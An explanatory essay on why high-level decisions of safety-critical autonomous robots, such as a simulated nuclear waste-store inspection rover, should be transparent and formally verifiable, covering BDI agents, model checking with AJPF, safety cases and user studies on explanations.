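# Transparency of decisions in safety-critical autonomous robots

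## What autonomous robots decide and what assurance means

An autonomous robot is a machine whose software makes decisions and acts on them without a person approving each one. It is safety-critical if a failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Proposed jobs for such robots include maintaining nuclear reactors and repairing wind turbines in the North Sea. Someone has to judge whether the software's decisions are acceptable, both before the robot starts work and for as long as it operates. That is much easier if the decisions are transparent, meaning that a person with the right access can find out what the system decided and on what basis.

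Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, and Matt Luckcuck, now at the University of Nottingham, wrote the white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) with three staff from the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck, 2022) summarises the position they developed with the ONR: high-level choices about what the robot does should be highly transparent and go through strong verification, while low-level decisions such as image classification may be beyond strong mathematical analysis. Whether this division is sensible depends on what counts as high-level and what the scrutiny is meant to achieve.

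### Automatic, adaptive, autonomous

The white paper uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain autonomy. An automatic cleaner follows the same path around the room, whatever state the room is in. An adaptive one might spend longer on the dirtiest patch, because its sensor readings feed back into its control. An autonomous one can do either, and it can also decide not to clean at all, because someone is asleep or the house will be empty tomorrow.

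An autonomous cleaning robot takes its surroundings into account, but its own goals and understanding of the situation determine what it does. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with an adaptive system, which does the same thing each time it meets the same situation, though it may come to recognise the situation a bit faster. An autonomous system might do something different on the tenth occasion, for instance because it has come to treat one of its sensors as inaccurate.

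What counts as a decision is not sharply defined. The white paper denies that a thermostat makes decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) says that it does, but that its behaviour is too simple for talk of goals and beliefs to help. The question matters more for a robot that works near people than for a thermostat. Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, gives the reason in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). An autonomous system is valuable because it can respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance, but this same ability makes it hard to be confident about what it will do.

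Autonomy also comes in degrees. Aerospace engineers use a scale called PACT, which runs from 0, where the human does everything except the actual operation, to 5, where the system acts and at most informs someone afterwards. The levels in between cover systems that only advise, systems that act once a human consents, and systems that act unless a human objects. Here, "autonomous" refers roughly to systems that act unless a human objects and to those higher on the scale.

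### From camera image to motor command

The group's running example is a four-wheeled Jackal rover that inspects drums in a nuclear waste store. It has done this only in simulation, and there are several versions of it. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) gave it a radiation sensor, 12 waypoints to visit and four requirements in plain English. The rover should inspect each waypoint as long as the radiation there is not high. It needs to inspect each waypoint only once. If the radiation is too high, it should abandon the mission and return to the entry point. The mission should end with either every waypoint inspected or a failure because of radiation.

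Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, use a version with a camera that looks for damage to the drums. Put the two versions together and the whole chain from seeing to moving looks like this:

1. The camera photographs a drum, and software turns the picture into a few true-or-false statements, such as "there is a cut" or "there is a rust stain". Software that does this job is a perception component. On a real robot it is usually a trained neural network, and an image classifier is one kind. This step is low-level. (Ferrando and Malvone don't build a classifier for their example. They assume that the image amounts to a grid in which each cell either contains an abnormality or doesn't.)
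2. The statements go to the decision layer, the software that chooses what the robot does next, which stores them as beliefs. A belief here is nothing mysterious, just an entry in a list. This is the hand-over point between the two levels.
3. The decision layer chooses. If there is no cut, go on to the next drum. If there is a cut, send a warning. If there is strong gamma radiation at a drum, go back to base for decontamination. This step is high-level.
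4. A standard navigation package plans a path to the chosen waypoint. This is low-level again.
5. A velocity controller turns the path into commands for the motors, which is as low-level as it gets.

The decision layer in step 3 is typically a BDI agent, a program written in terms of explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. In a related simulation, described in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), the agent has only four high-level actions. It sends each one as a message to the robot's control software, which determines how to carry it out.

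Designers have some freedom in which decisions they assign to an agent and which they leave to other software. The inspection rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) has one agent that picks the hottest location on a map as the next goal, a planner that computes obstacle-free routes to it, and a second agent that picks the shortest route. On the Jackal, the navigation package chooses the route instead.

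High-level choices are easiest to recognise where designers disagree about them, as they do about what a rover should do when it measures high radiation. The waste-store rover drives back to the entrance. The Curiosity rover skips the waypoint until the level has dropped. The robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) has a caution mode, in which it continues along its route at reduced speed, and an emergency mode, in which it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. All of these policies are defensible, but someone has to retrieve a robot that halts in a radioactive aisle, and one that drives back may bring contamination with it. People who know the store have to decide which policy is better, because no sensor reading can settle that. They can decide only if they can find out which policy the software contains.

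The image classifier is low-level because it interprets data and does not choose an action, but its mistakes can do as much harm as a bad choice. Suppose it misses a cut in a drum. "Cut" never enters the list of beliefs, so the decision layer applies its rule correctly and the rover moves to the next drum without reporting the damage. Ferrando and Malvone describe a related problem. Standard monitoring software treats a missing statement as a false one, so it does not distinguish a drum with no cut from a drum that the camera couldn't see properly.

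According to the white paper, developers of perception components should therefore keep misinterpretations rare and ensure that a misinterpretation does not lead to unsafe behaviour. If they can't ensure this directly, they should add a governor, a simple, analysable component that checks the opaque component's output while the robot runs and can block or replace it. Some newer robots have no separate perception component to check, because they run on an end-to-end policy, a single trained model that maps sensor data to movement commands or trajectories.

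### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues (2020) split the high-level part again, which gives three layers, and they use flying to explain them. The reactions layer handles low-level feedback between the machine and its environment, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. The rules layer contains explicit descriptions of required behaviour, like the rules of the air. The principles layer handles situations that the rules don't cover or get wrong, and its human counterpart is airmanship, the good sense people expect of a pilot.

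The vacuum cleaner needs only the first two layers, reactions and rules. Reactions cover sensing, positioning and driving around. Rules cover the cleaning schedule and the exception for a dinner party, which a designer can foresee. In a driverless underground train, the on-board control and signalling computers handle reactions, while rules cover planning the journey and the station stops. A train that has no staff on board or chooses its own route will meet unusual situations that call for the third layer.

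That layer's role is clearest when a drone is about to crash. The drone can stay inside its permitted zone and come down on a populated area, or cross the boundary into empty land and tell air traffic control that it is doing so. Crossing breaks a rule, so a drone that only had rules would stay inside the zone, but Fisher and colleagues take it as obvious that crossing is right.

They call this a framework and not an architecture because the software doesn't have to consist of three matching modules. The framework sorts decisions by what an assessor could check them against. Decisions in the rules layer can often be checked against a text, such as a regulation or a list of requirements. All four of the waste-store rover's requirements belong to this layer. The requirements don't cover what the rover should do if an injured worker is blocking its way back to the entrance, which is a matter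 of principles.

### Transparent, explainable, interpretable, verified

Arguments about robots go wrong when people use "transparency" and "explainability" loosely. Suppose the rover turns round at the seventh waypoint and heads for the entrance. The decision was transparent if an engineer with access to the code and the log can establish that the radiation reading was 260 and the limit was 250. Explainability also requires that the system can give an account of the decision that its audience understands, and that audience may be an operator with no access to the code rather than the engineer.

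Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a trained model's internal workings. A component is opaque when nobody can practically recover the reasons for its output, even with full access to its code and parameters. Publishing a neural network's code and parameters therefore does not make it transparent in the sense that matters here, because people still can't tell why it classified this drum as undamaged.

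A robot's reasons matter because an assessor who sees only its behaviour can't tell a fault from a sound decision. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have a false belief about the limit, or it may have worked out that speeding up briefly is the best way to avoid an accident. They cite a principle from the engineers' association IEEE that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable", but add that the principle is too general to certify a robot against.

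Verification, which is separate from transparency, means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement, by proof, exhaustive checking, simulation or test. (Model checking, the exhaustive kind, automatically explores every reachable state of a program or model to see whether a property always holds.) A rule can be readable and still be wrong. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), a reading of 250 or more sends the rover back for decontamination. Anybody can read that rule, but the researchers chose the limit arbitrarily for their demonstration, and it might be far too high for a real store.

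The requirement itself can also be weaker than it looks. One of the properties that Ferrando and Malvone monitor is

$$\Diamond(c \land \bigcirc w)$$

where $c$ stands for a cut and $w$ for a warning. In words: at some point the rover finds a cut and, at the next step, signals a warning. That is what they set out to check. But a rover that reported one cut and then ignored ten more would satisfy it. Someone who wanted a warning for every cut would need $\Box(c \Rightarrow \bigcirc w)$, "always, if there is a cut, a warning follows". A verification result is worth no more than the requirement behind it, which is why engineers distinguish verification from validation. Dstl puts the two as questions: did we build the thing right, and did we build the right thing?

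Conversely, a component can go through extensive verification and remain opaque. Testers can measure how often a network misclassifies images, and they can alter a few pixels to see whether it now classifies a red traffic light as green. Even if the results are very good, the testers still can't say why the network gave any particular answer.

### From hazard to sign-off

A developer who wanted to use the rover in a real store would begin by identifying hazards, the possible sources of harm. Radiation is an obvious hazard, but others are easier to miss. Luckcuck and colleagues did not simulate the rover's battery and assumed that it would last. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a hazard assessment would have to cover what happens if the rover loses power halfway down an aisle. The white paper also recommends including ethical hazards, such as a robot's data collection turning into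 surveillance of the people who work with it. Each hazard carries a risk, which combines how likely the failure is with how bad the consequences would be.

Developers derive requirements from the hazards they identify. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* describes a rover for which a hazard analysis helped define 28 requirements, which the team then wrote in a formal notation and verified. Robots that learn their behaviour need this kind of analysis too. The University of York describes a robot arm trained with AI to work in the sealed gloveboxes where nuclear workers handle radioactive material. The team conducted a safety analysis of the arm with deployment in mind.

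Next the developer collects evidence. Some of it concerns the process: how the team built the system and whether it followed the procedures it claims to have followed. The rest concerns the product and comes mostly from verification and testing. Test reports alone don't explain why the system is safe enough, so the developer arranges the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The context is part of the claim, so an argument for a store with fixed aisles and no people in it does not carry over to a store where workers walk about.

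A good safety case provides assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Dstl insists that assurance is not a guarantee. It also wants developers to look for evidence against their own system, and says that a team that finds none probably hasn't looked hard enough.

Next, a regulator or other assessor formally accepts that the system may be used. This step is called sign-off, and its legal requirements vary between countries and industries. Sign-off is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. Fisher and colleagues (2018) describe a certified system as one that legally counts as "safe enough". They also doubt that the usual procedure fits autonomous systems, because it tends to assume that the hazards are finite, can be identified beforehand, and will stay the same for the life of the machine.

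If that doubt is right, a lot depends on oversight, the ability of operators, assessors, regulators and investigators to examine a system's behaviour and to correct or stop it. One basic measure, recommended in the white paper, is for developers to keep a remote control as a backup, so that an operator can take over or make the robot safe when the autonomous software fails. A remote control doesn't help someone investigating an accident afterwards, who needs to know what was on the rover's list of beliefs when it turned round and which rule it applied.

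## The argument that high-level decisions must be open to examination

An investigator can look up a rover's beliefs and rules only if its designers built it to store them explicitly. A rover that used a single neural network to turn camera images into wheel movements would have no such list of beliefs or set of rules. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck want designers of safety-critical robots to write out the high-level decisions, and regulators to require this.

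### The seven recommendations

The 2021 white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, is for developers. Its authors meant it as an add-on to existing standards for robots, control systems and safety-critical software, which give no guidance on autonomy. It comes down to seven recommendations:

1. Assure the hardware as well as the software. In a radioactive store, that includes finding out whether the casing, the cable insulation and even the lubricants can stand the radiation.
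2. Put ethical risks into the hazard assessment, next to safety and security risks.
3. Combine proof, simulation and physical tests, and use the strongest methods on the components that matter most to safety.
4. Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible.
5. Define clearly which tasks and missions the robot will perform.
6. Keep checking the robot while it runs, because assumptions from the design stage may turn out to be false.
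7. Make every requirement traceable through the design and the development process into the finished robot.

Transparency is fourth on the list, but several of the other items depend on it. Developers can only prove properties of something precisely defined, and they can only trace a requirement through to the robot if they can identify the part that implements it. They should choose a way to implement autonomy as they would choose a programming language for safety-critical software, with ease of verification and understanding among the key factors. For decisions, this favours an agent with explicit rules over machine learning. The white paper allows opaque statistical techniques only where they are necessary, and it advises against robots that continue learning after deployment unless there is no other way.

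Fisher and colleagues go further in their 2022 article, writing that for high-level choices transparency and strong verification are "possible and should be considered essential". The white paper had asked only for as much of both as possible. The article also calls on regulators and policymakers to legislate for minimum standards of both. The ONR staff who helped to write the white paper did not co-author the article, so the word "essential" should be attributed to the academics rather than the regulator.

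### The premises

Neither text sets the argument out formally. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. The robot's software makes choices that no person approves one by one, and a bad choice could injure someone. (Empirical)
2. Nobody should put such a robot to work without good grounds for believing that its choices will be acceptable, including in situations that nobody has tried. (Normative)
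3. Physical tests can't supply those grounds on their own, because they are dangerous early in development and never cover every situation. (Empirical)
4. If designers write the decision logic out as explicit rules, people can read it, and tools can check it against the requirements in every situation that the model covers. (Empirical)
5. Designers can write high-level decisions out in this way. (Empirical)
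6. Where designers of a safety-critical robot can make its decisions open to examination, they should have to. (Normative)

Therefore high-level decisions must be open to examination and verification.

The claim that physical tests are dangerous and cover only a sample of situations is stronger on the second point, because simulation removes much of the danger. The white paper cites a 2017 study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a crude simulation. But those bugs were already known. Although simulation lets a team run many more tests safely, the tests are still a sample.

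The claim about explicit rules depends on how many there are. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser asked whether 100,000 rules would be any more transparent than a statistical model with 100,000 nodes. Fisher answered that high-level rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but that the methods of proof do not scale so well. He therefore wants to keep the agent as small as possible, and hoped that a good logical language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100. He also keeps the agent small by putting planning into separate low-level modules, so that the agent only chooses between finished plans. The argument tends to obscure the risk that all of those plans are unsafe. If the planner offers three routes that all pass too close to a worker, the worker can be hurt even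 if the agent's choice between them is faultless and fully verified.

Many designers of research robots, including the waste-store rover, have written high-level decisions out explicitly. The evidence for commercial robots is thinner. Fisher told Muehlhauser that aerospace and automotive engineers seemed to be building separate decision modules increasingly often, but he called his information anecdotal. Designers of end-to-end policies have since taken the opposite approach, and they would say that their robots have no decision layer to examine. Fisher and colleagues would have to reply that "possible" refers to the job and not to the particular robot, so if somebody could build a rover for this store with readable decisions, a developer who built one without them made a choice and must answer for it.

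Although high-level decisions can be examined, no experiment can establish that examining them is essential. The white paper argues in passing that when software takes over decisions from a person, it becomes possible to examine how those decisions are made, and that it would be a waste not to do so. This is a good reason to examine them, but it is much too weak to justify making examination compulsory.

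Fisher and colleagues give a better reason in the 2022 article, where they say that developers must be able to demonstrate that they have reduced all identified hazards "as much as is reasonably practicable". British safety law uses this language, and it roughly means that whoever creates a risk must take the available precautions unless the cost is far out of proportion to the benefit. Under a duty like that, it is serious for developers to admit that they could have checked something and didn't, so a check that is possible is also required, as long as it is affordable.

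Requiring transparency may reduce performance, though. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes Nusser (2009), who observed that interpretable methods usually predict less well than those that are hard to interpret. If an opaque learned decision-maker would injure fewer people than a set of rules, the duty to reduce hazards would favour using it. The white paper accepts opaque techniques "where they are necessary" but doesn't define "necessary", so its rule could cover this case or exclude it.

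### Why a certifier needs reasons

Checking behaviour is enough for some machines. In the workshop slides *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021) explains that in a predictable, known environment, engineers can list every decision the machine might face and program the answers in advance. An assessor can then check each answer. In an uncertain environment the list can't be complete, but the assessor can still examine how the robot chooses, because that process stays the same when the situation is new. Fisher therefore wants to verify why decisions are made, as well as which decisions are made.

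The speeding-car example from Fisher and colleagues (2020) shows how an assessor can use a car's reasons for its decisions. Suppose two cars are both doing 70 in a 50 zone, the first because it has misidentified the limit as 70, the second to get out of the way of a lorry. Their speed logs are identical, but an assessor should respond to the two cases differently. The first car's decision layer worked correctly with bad information, so the fault is in the map or the sign-reading software, and the car will probably speed again at the next sign of that kind. The second car has no fault, but it followed a policy of breaking the limit in emergencies, and somebody has to decide whether to allow that policy.

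Whether a car may speed in an emergency may depend on the country. Fisher and colleagues note in a footnote that German law, when they wrote, did not permit drivers to exceed the limit even in a life-threatening situation, because nobody may endanger one life to save another. A German certifier would have to reject both the car that speeds because of a defect and the car that speeds as a matter of policy. If the decision-maker were opaque, the certifier couldn't tell whether a defect or a policy had caused the speeding, or whether there had been a reason for it at all.

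A BDI agent makes the reason something that engineers can state and check. In a 2013 paper from which Muehlhauser quotes, Fisher and his co-authors define a rational agent as one that has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them if necessary. For the waste-store rover, a requirement about reasons could look like this:

$$\Box(a \Rightarrow B\,h)$$

Here $a$ stands for "the rover abandons its mission because of radiation", $h$ for "the radiation is high", and $B\,h$ for "the rover believes the radiation is high". The requirement is that the rover never abandons its mission because of radiation unless it believes the radiation is high. In an agent, $B\,h$ is an entry in the list of beliefs, so a program can check the requirement, but in a neural network nobody can say in advance which numbers, if any, represent $B\,h$.

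The formula is also limited because it depends on whether the rover believes $h$ (written $B\,h$), not on whether $h$ is true. A rover with a broken radiation sensor could satisfy it while repeatedly abandoning safe missions.

Others had wanted readable reasons before Fisher. MIRI collects similar statements going back to 1977, when Margaret Boden wanted AI programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that people could keep control of them. The Manchester group added a way to build the explicit part and a method to verify it.

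### What opacity takes away

Two hypothetical rovers in the same waste store have behaved identically in every test so far. One chooses its next move using written rules, and the other uses a trained network whose choices nobody can explain.

The developer has to trace each requirement to something in the robot. For example, one requirement is to abandon the mission if the radiation is too high. In the first rover, an engineer can point to the rule that implements this requirement and to the limit of 250, and the assessor can ask why it is 250. For the second rover, the engineer can show the training data and the tests that the network passed, but no part of the network corresponds to the requirement. The white paper singles out traceability as crucial for organisations that have to justify using an autonomous system.

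The safety case then has to argue that the robot deals with the known hazards. Fisher and colleagues (2020) stress that this runs in two directions: the system must do what people want, and it must also not do what they don't want. The second is harder because much of it is too obvious for anyone to write down. They give the example of an air traffic control system whose only requirement is to keep aircraft apart. It could comply by grounding all of them. With written rules, model checking can search for a bad outcome through everything the modelled robot could do. With the opaque rover, the developer can only report that the bad outcome hasn't turned up yet. (Readable rules are no help with a hazard that nobody thought of. MIRI quotes John Fox, who warned in 1993 that formal methods are only as sound as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards.)

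The two rovers differ most in untested cases. Suppose a drum has a cut and also gives off strong gamma radiation, and the test team never tried that combination. Under one rule, the first rover should send a warning, and under another it should go back for decontamination. An engineer can read the rules to find out whether the rover sends the warning before it leaves, and can fix them if they don't specify the order. The only way to find out what the second rover does is to test it, and that test would still leave other cases unknown, such as a drum with a rust stain. Keeping more logs doesn't solve the problem of untested cases. Fisher and colleagues (2020) consider certifying a system from logs of its real runs, and conclude that such a certificate would cover only the observed runs.

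According to the white paper, developers should assess every software change against the original design and verification evidence to make sure the safety properties still hold. If the limit drops from 250 to 200, the assessor can see the one line that changed and run the checks again. If the team used a proof assistant, they can sometimes replay the old proof on the new version and work by hand only on the parts the change affects. Retraining a network, by contrast, can change a very large number of weights at once. The developer can repeat all the old tests on the new network, which may be easy in simulation, but nobody can tell from the changed weights which new tests the network needs.

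Finally, the person with the remote control has to know when to use it. When the rover turns round at the seventh waypoint with a radiation reading of 100, a supervisor who knows the rules can tell that this is wrong and take over, whereas a supervisor of the opaque rover has no particular expectation and will probably wait. The white paper's partial remedy is to make sure that operators understand the limits that a governor enforces. The supervisor can then notice when the robot breaks a limit, but not when it does something pointless within the limits.

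### Do people who see the reasons judge better?

The supervisor case assumes that people use a machine better when they can see the reasons for its decisions. Experiments have raised doubts about this assumption.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each decided 200 times which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. An automated adviser recommended a vehicle each time and was right in 75% of cases. In half of the missions, the students saw little more than how the adviser weighted its criteria. In the other half, they also saw its calculation, including which environmental factors it had counted and by how much. When they could see the calculation, the students accepted correct advice more often (91% of the time against 86%), decided about a second faster and trusted the adviser more. But they rejected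 wrong advice at practically the same rate, 73% against 72%.

The students accepted more than a quarter of the adviser's wrong recommendations, even though the mistakes were visible on the screen as a missing symbol or a wrong number in a graph. Some students also saw the adviser's confidence level. This group caught 74% of its errors when it was "somewhat" confident, but only 64% when it was "highly" confident.

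Explanations in words can be worse. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made their own choice before seeing an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to the AI's choice in 76.7% of the cases where switching was right and 73.3% of the cases where it was wrong. An experiment described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the whole field, may explain this. People took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not weigh its content.

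Another experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of the tasks right when working alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation, while their confidence rose. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying its answers. Judging by its test statistics, the study had only about 27 participants.

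Inaccurate explanations can also reduce users' confidence in a machine that works well. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a test in which a driverless car always drove equally well, but the accuracy of its explanations varied. As the explanations got worse, people's willingness to rely on the car fell from 3.65 to 1.60 on a ten-point scale, and they thought less of its driving.

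The study closest to Fisher's proposal is *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* by Winikoff (2026), one of Fisher's co-authors on the 2020 paper. Winikoff generated explanations directly from an agent's goals, beliefs and preferences. Full explanations quickly get long. His example agent gives six factors to explain why it fetched its own staff card on the way to making coffee, including that Ann is not in her office. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, why it took its own card and not a colleague's, and needs only two factors. Winikoff analysed the responses of 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and got full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given the full explanation were less convinced that the machine had done the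 right thing than those given none. He suspects that the full version was too long or too complicated. The machines in his scenarios were trustworthy, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would help people catch a bad decision.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust dropped about equally whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave one. The best result for accuracy comes from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), where explanations shown only when a user's trust was low improved the final decisions in those moments by 10–19%, although showing them all the time could do harm. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, explanations made no significant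 difference to trust, but the correctness of the plans did.

Most of these participants were judging an adviser's recommendations rather than supervising a robot, so the numbers won't carry over to a waste store. Still, the results offer little evidence that showing people a machine's reasons reliably helps them spot its mistakes.

Fisher and colleagues make the good reply that an assessor doesn't need to be persuaded of anything. An explanation is a further output of the system and can be fluent but false, whereas a rule in the decision layer is what the robot will actually execute. The assessor can spend weeks examining the rule and can have a program check it against the requirements, with a result that doesn't depend on how convincing the rule looks. The experiments with persuasive text therefore don't undermine the argument.

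The reply doesn't fully answer the evidence from students who saw the adviser's actual calculation and missed the errors in it. They were novices with 25 seconds per decision. Professional assessors would presumably do better, but none of these studies tested any. The reply is therefore strongest when a program does the checking, though people still have to write the requirements and notice when one is missing.

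The reply doesn't help with public trust, which Fisher and colleagues' 2022 article gives as a second reason for transparency, alongside sign-off. If people trust a machine more because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains, their trust is poor evidence that the machine is safe. Nor does the reply much help the supervisor, who has seconds rather than weeks. For remote-controlled robots, and by extension for autonomous ones, the white paper calls for developers to demonstrate through user studies that users are both competent and confident. A developer who measured only confidence could get a very good result even if operators approved a quarter of the robot's mistakes.

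## How a robot's decision layer can be verified

A program can check a decision layer only if the layer is written in a form the program can work through. Fisher, Dennis and their co-authors often write it in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents, and check it with a tool called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). The waste-store rover's decision layer is a Gwendolen program whose main plans take up about 15 lines.

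### A plan and its guard

A BDI agent has a list of beliefs, such as "waypoint 5 comes after waypoint 4" or "the radiation is orange", and a list of goals, such as "inspect waypoint 5". The programmer gives it a set of plans. A goal counts as an intention once the agent has selected a plan for it. The agent works in a loop in which it reads its sensor data, updates its beliefs, finds a plan that fits, and carries out the plan's next step.

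Every Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, usually a new goal or a new belief. The guard lists conditions that have to hold before the agent may use the plan, and the body lists what to do. In the code that Luckcuck and colleagues published for the rover, the plan for driving to a waypoint amounts to this:

```
WHEN  there is a new goal: inspect waypoint N
IF    the agent does not believe the radiation is red
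      and does not believe the radiation is orange
      and does not believe it is already going to the exit
      and has the coordinates of waypoint N among its beliefs
THEN  add the belief "going to N"
      tell the navigation software to move to those coordinates
```

Under other plans, when the navigation software reports that the rover has arrived, the agent inspects the waypoint, adds the belief "inspected N" and takes on the goal of inspecting the next one. When the agent gains a belief that the radiation is red or orange, and the rover isn't already on its way out, the agent sends it to the exit.

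The radiation conditions require only that the agent's list contain no belief that the radiation is red or orange, not that the agent believe it is low. In Gwendolen, anything missing from the list counts as not believed. Going by this plan alone, a rover with a loose sensor cable would drive on, because without a reading it would have no belief that there is danger. A more cautious condition would be "believes the radiation is green". Someone who knows the store could spot this problem by reading a few lines, and Fisher and colleagues want to make that kind of examination possible.

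### Following every branch

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) consider testing and simulation insufficient on their own, so they turn to formal methods such as model checking in their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*. Most model checkers work on a simplified model of the program, so engineers have to trust that the model matches the code. AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, avoids this problem by running the code itself.

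It can do this because Gwendolen programs run on an interpreter written in Java. AJPF uses Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine that saves the state of the program wherever more than one thing could happen next, follows one possibility, then goes back and follows the others. AJPF adds a language for stating properties of agents. Besides "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$), it has $B$ for what the agent believes, $G$ for its goals, $I$ for its intentions and $A$ for the action it has just taken. AJPF is slow because running real code through every branch usually takes much longer than exploring a simplified model.

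### What the agent believes instead of what happens

The obvious safety property is $\Box\neg bad$: nothing bad ever happens. To prove it for the rover, an engineer would have to model the radiation, the wheels, the floor and any people in the store, and the proof would be only as good as the model. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) object that the assumptions in such a model sit deep in its code, where users and even the modellers may overlook them. They check a different property:

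$$\Box B\,\neg bad$$

Dennis and colleagues consider it most important to establish that a decision-maker never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They read this as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Checking this property doesn't require a model of the world, because it concerns only the agent's own beliefs and choices. In many of the systems they have in mind, engineers already trust the control software and want to know whether the agent decides as a human operator would with the same information.

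The formula is slightly stronger than the English sentence because it requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no information satisfies the sentence, since it never believes that something bad is happening, but it doesn't satisfy the formula. The difference matters when a sensor stops sending data. The rover's guard only checks that the rover doesn't believe there is danger, whereas the cruise control that Dennis and colleagues wrote for a car lets the car accelerate only if it believes that the distance to the car in front is safe.

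In place of the world, they use a small program that sends the agent random perceptions. Each time the agent acts, this program produces a new combination, and AJPF explores every combination that it could have produced. (To limit the number of cases, they assume that reasoning takes no time, so perceptions change only when the agent acts.)

The cruise control is small enough to work through by hand. The agent receives four yes/no perceptions: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. With $n$ yes/no perceptions there are $2^n$ combinations, so here there are $2^4 = 16$. The property to check is that the car accelerates only if the agent believes the distance is safe:

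$$\Box(A\,accelerate \Rightarrow B\,safe)$$

Sorted by what the agent's plans allow, the combinations come out like this:

| Distance safe | Driver brakes | Driver accelerates | At speed limit | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | either | 8 | no plan allows acceleration |
| yes | yes | either | either | 4 | brake |
| yes | no | yes | either | 2 | accelerate |
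| yes | no | no | no | 1 | accelerate |
| yes | no | no | yes | 1 | hold speed |

The car accelerates in three of the 16 cases, and the distance is safe in all three, so the property holds for a single step. AJPF must also check sequences of steps, because the plans react to changes and an earlier input can affect a later choice. Three steps allow $16^3 = 4{,}096$ sequences. A version of the agent that changes lanes has seven perceptions, so there are 128 combinations per step and more than two million sequences of three steps. AJPF doesn't follow all of these separately, since many lead to a state it has already explored, but each additional yes/no perception still doubles the number of possible inputs at every step.

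In four of the 16 combinations, the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues included these cases and point out that a faulty sensor could report both at once.

### Rubble, satellites and cars

Dennis and colleagues tried the method on three systems. The simplest is a robot that searches a 3×3 grid of rubble for a buried person. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will find the person, so they added the assumptions that the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the person stays still. A theorem prover then derived from these assumptions and the verified property that the robot finds the person. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still, since the robot and the person might keep missing each other.

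The satellite software is a harder test, because its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. It moves satellites into formation in low Earth orbit and switches to a spare fuel line when one breaks. The team had already tested it on physical models in a laboratory and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures at chosen moments. Model checking still found gaps, which is the paper's best evidence that exhaustive checking finds mistakes that testing misses. For example, the agent needed extra plans for when a thruster it had just repaired reported another fault.

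Dennis and colleagues give state counts and run times for the satellites only. These are some of them:

| What they verified | Failures allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite reaches its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| It reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken | any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It reaches its position after repairing a break | one thruster, always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
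| The lead agent gets four satellites into a line | none | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The lead agent never gives one satellite two positions | none | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| The lead agent moves them from a square to a line | none | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

(Each result also assumes some cooperation from the rest of the system, for instance that the planning software delivers a plan when the agent asks for one.)

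When three thrusters could break, there were about 500 times as many states as when none could, and the check took about 470 times as long. But the number of states is only a rough guide to the time. The check with 1,381 states took longer than the one with 1,563 because some states take more logical reasoning to generate. The team used a dual-core laptop with a 2012 version of its operating system. A current machine would be faster, but that doesn't help much against doubling. The team also wanted to prove that a satellite reaches its position whichever of the three thrusters breaks, but had to settle for one thruster because the full problem was too large to construct in reasonable time.

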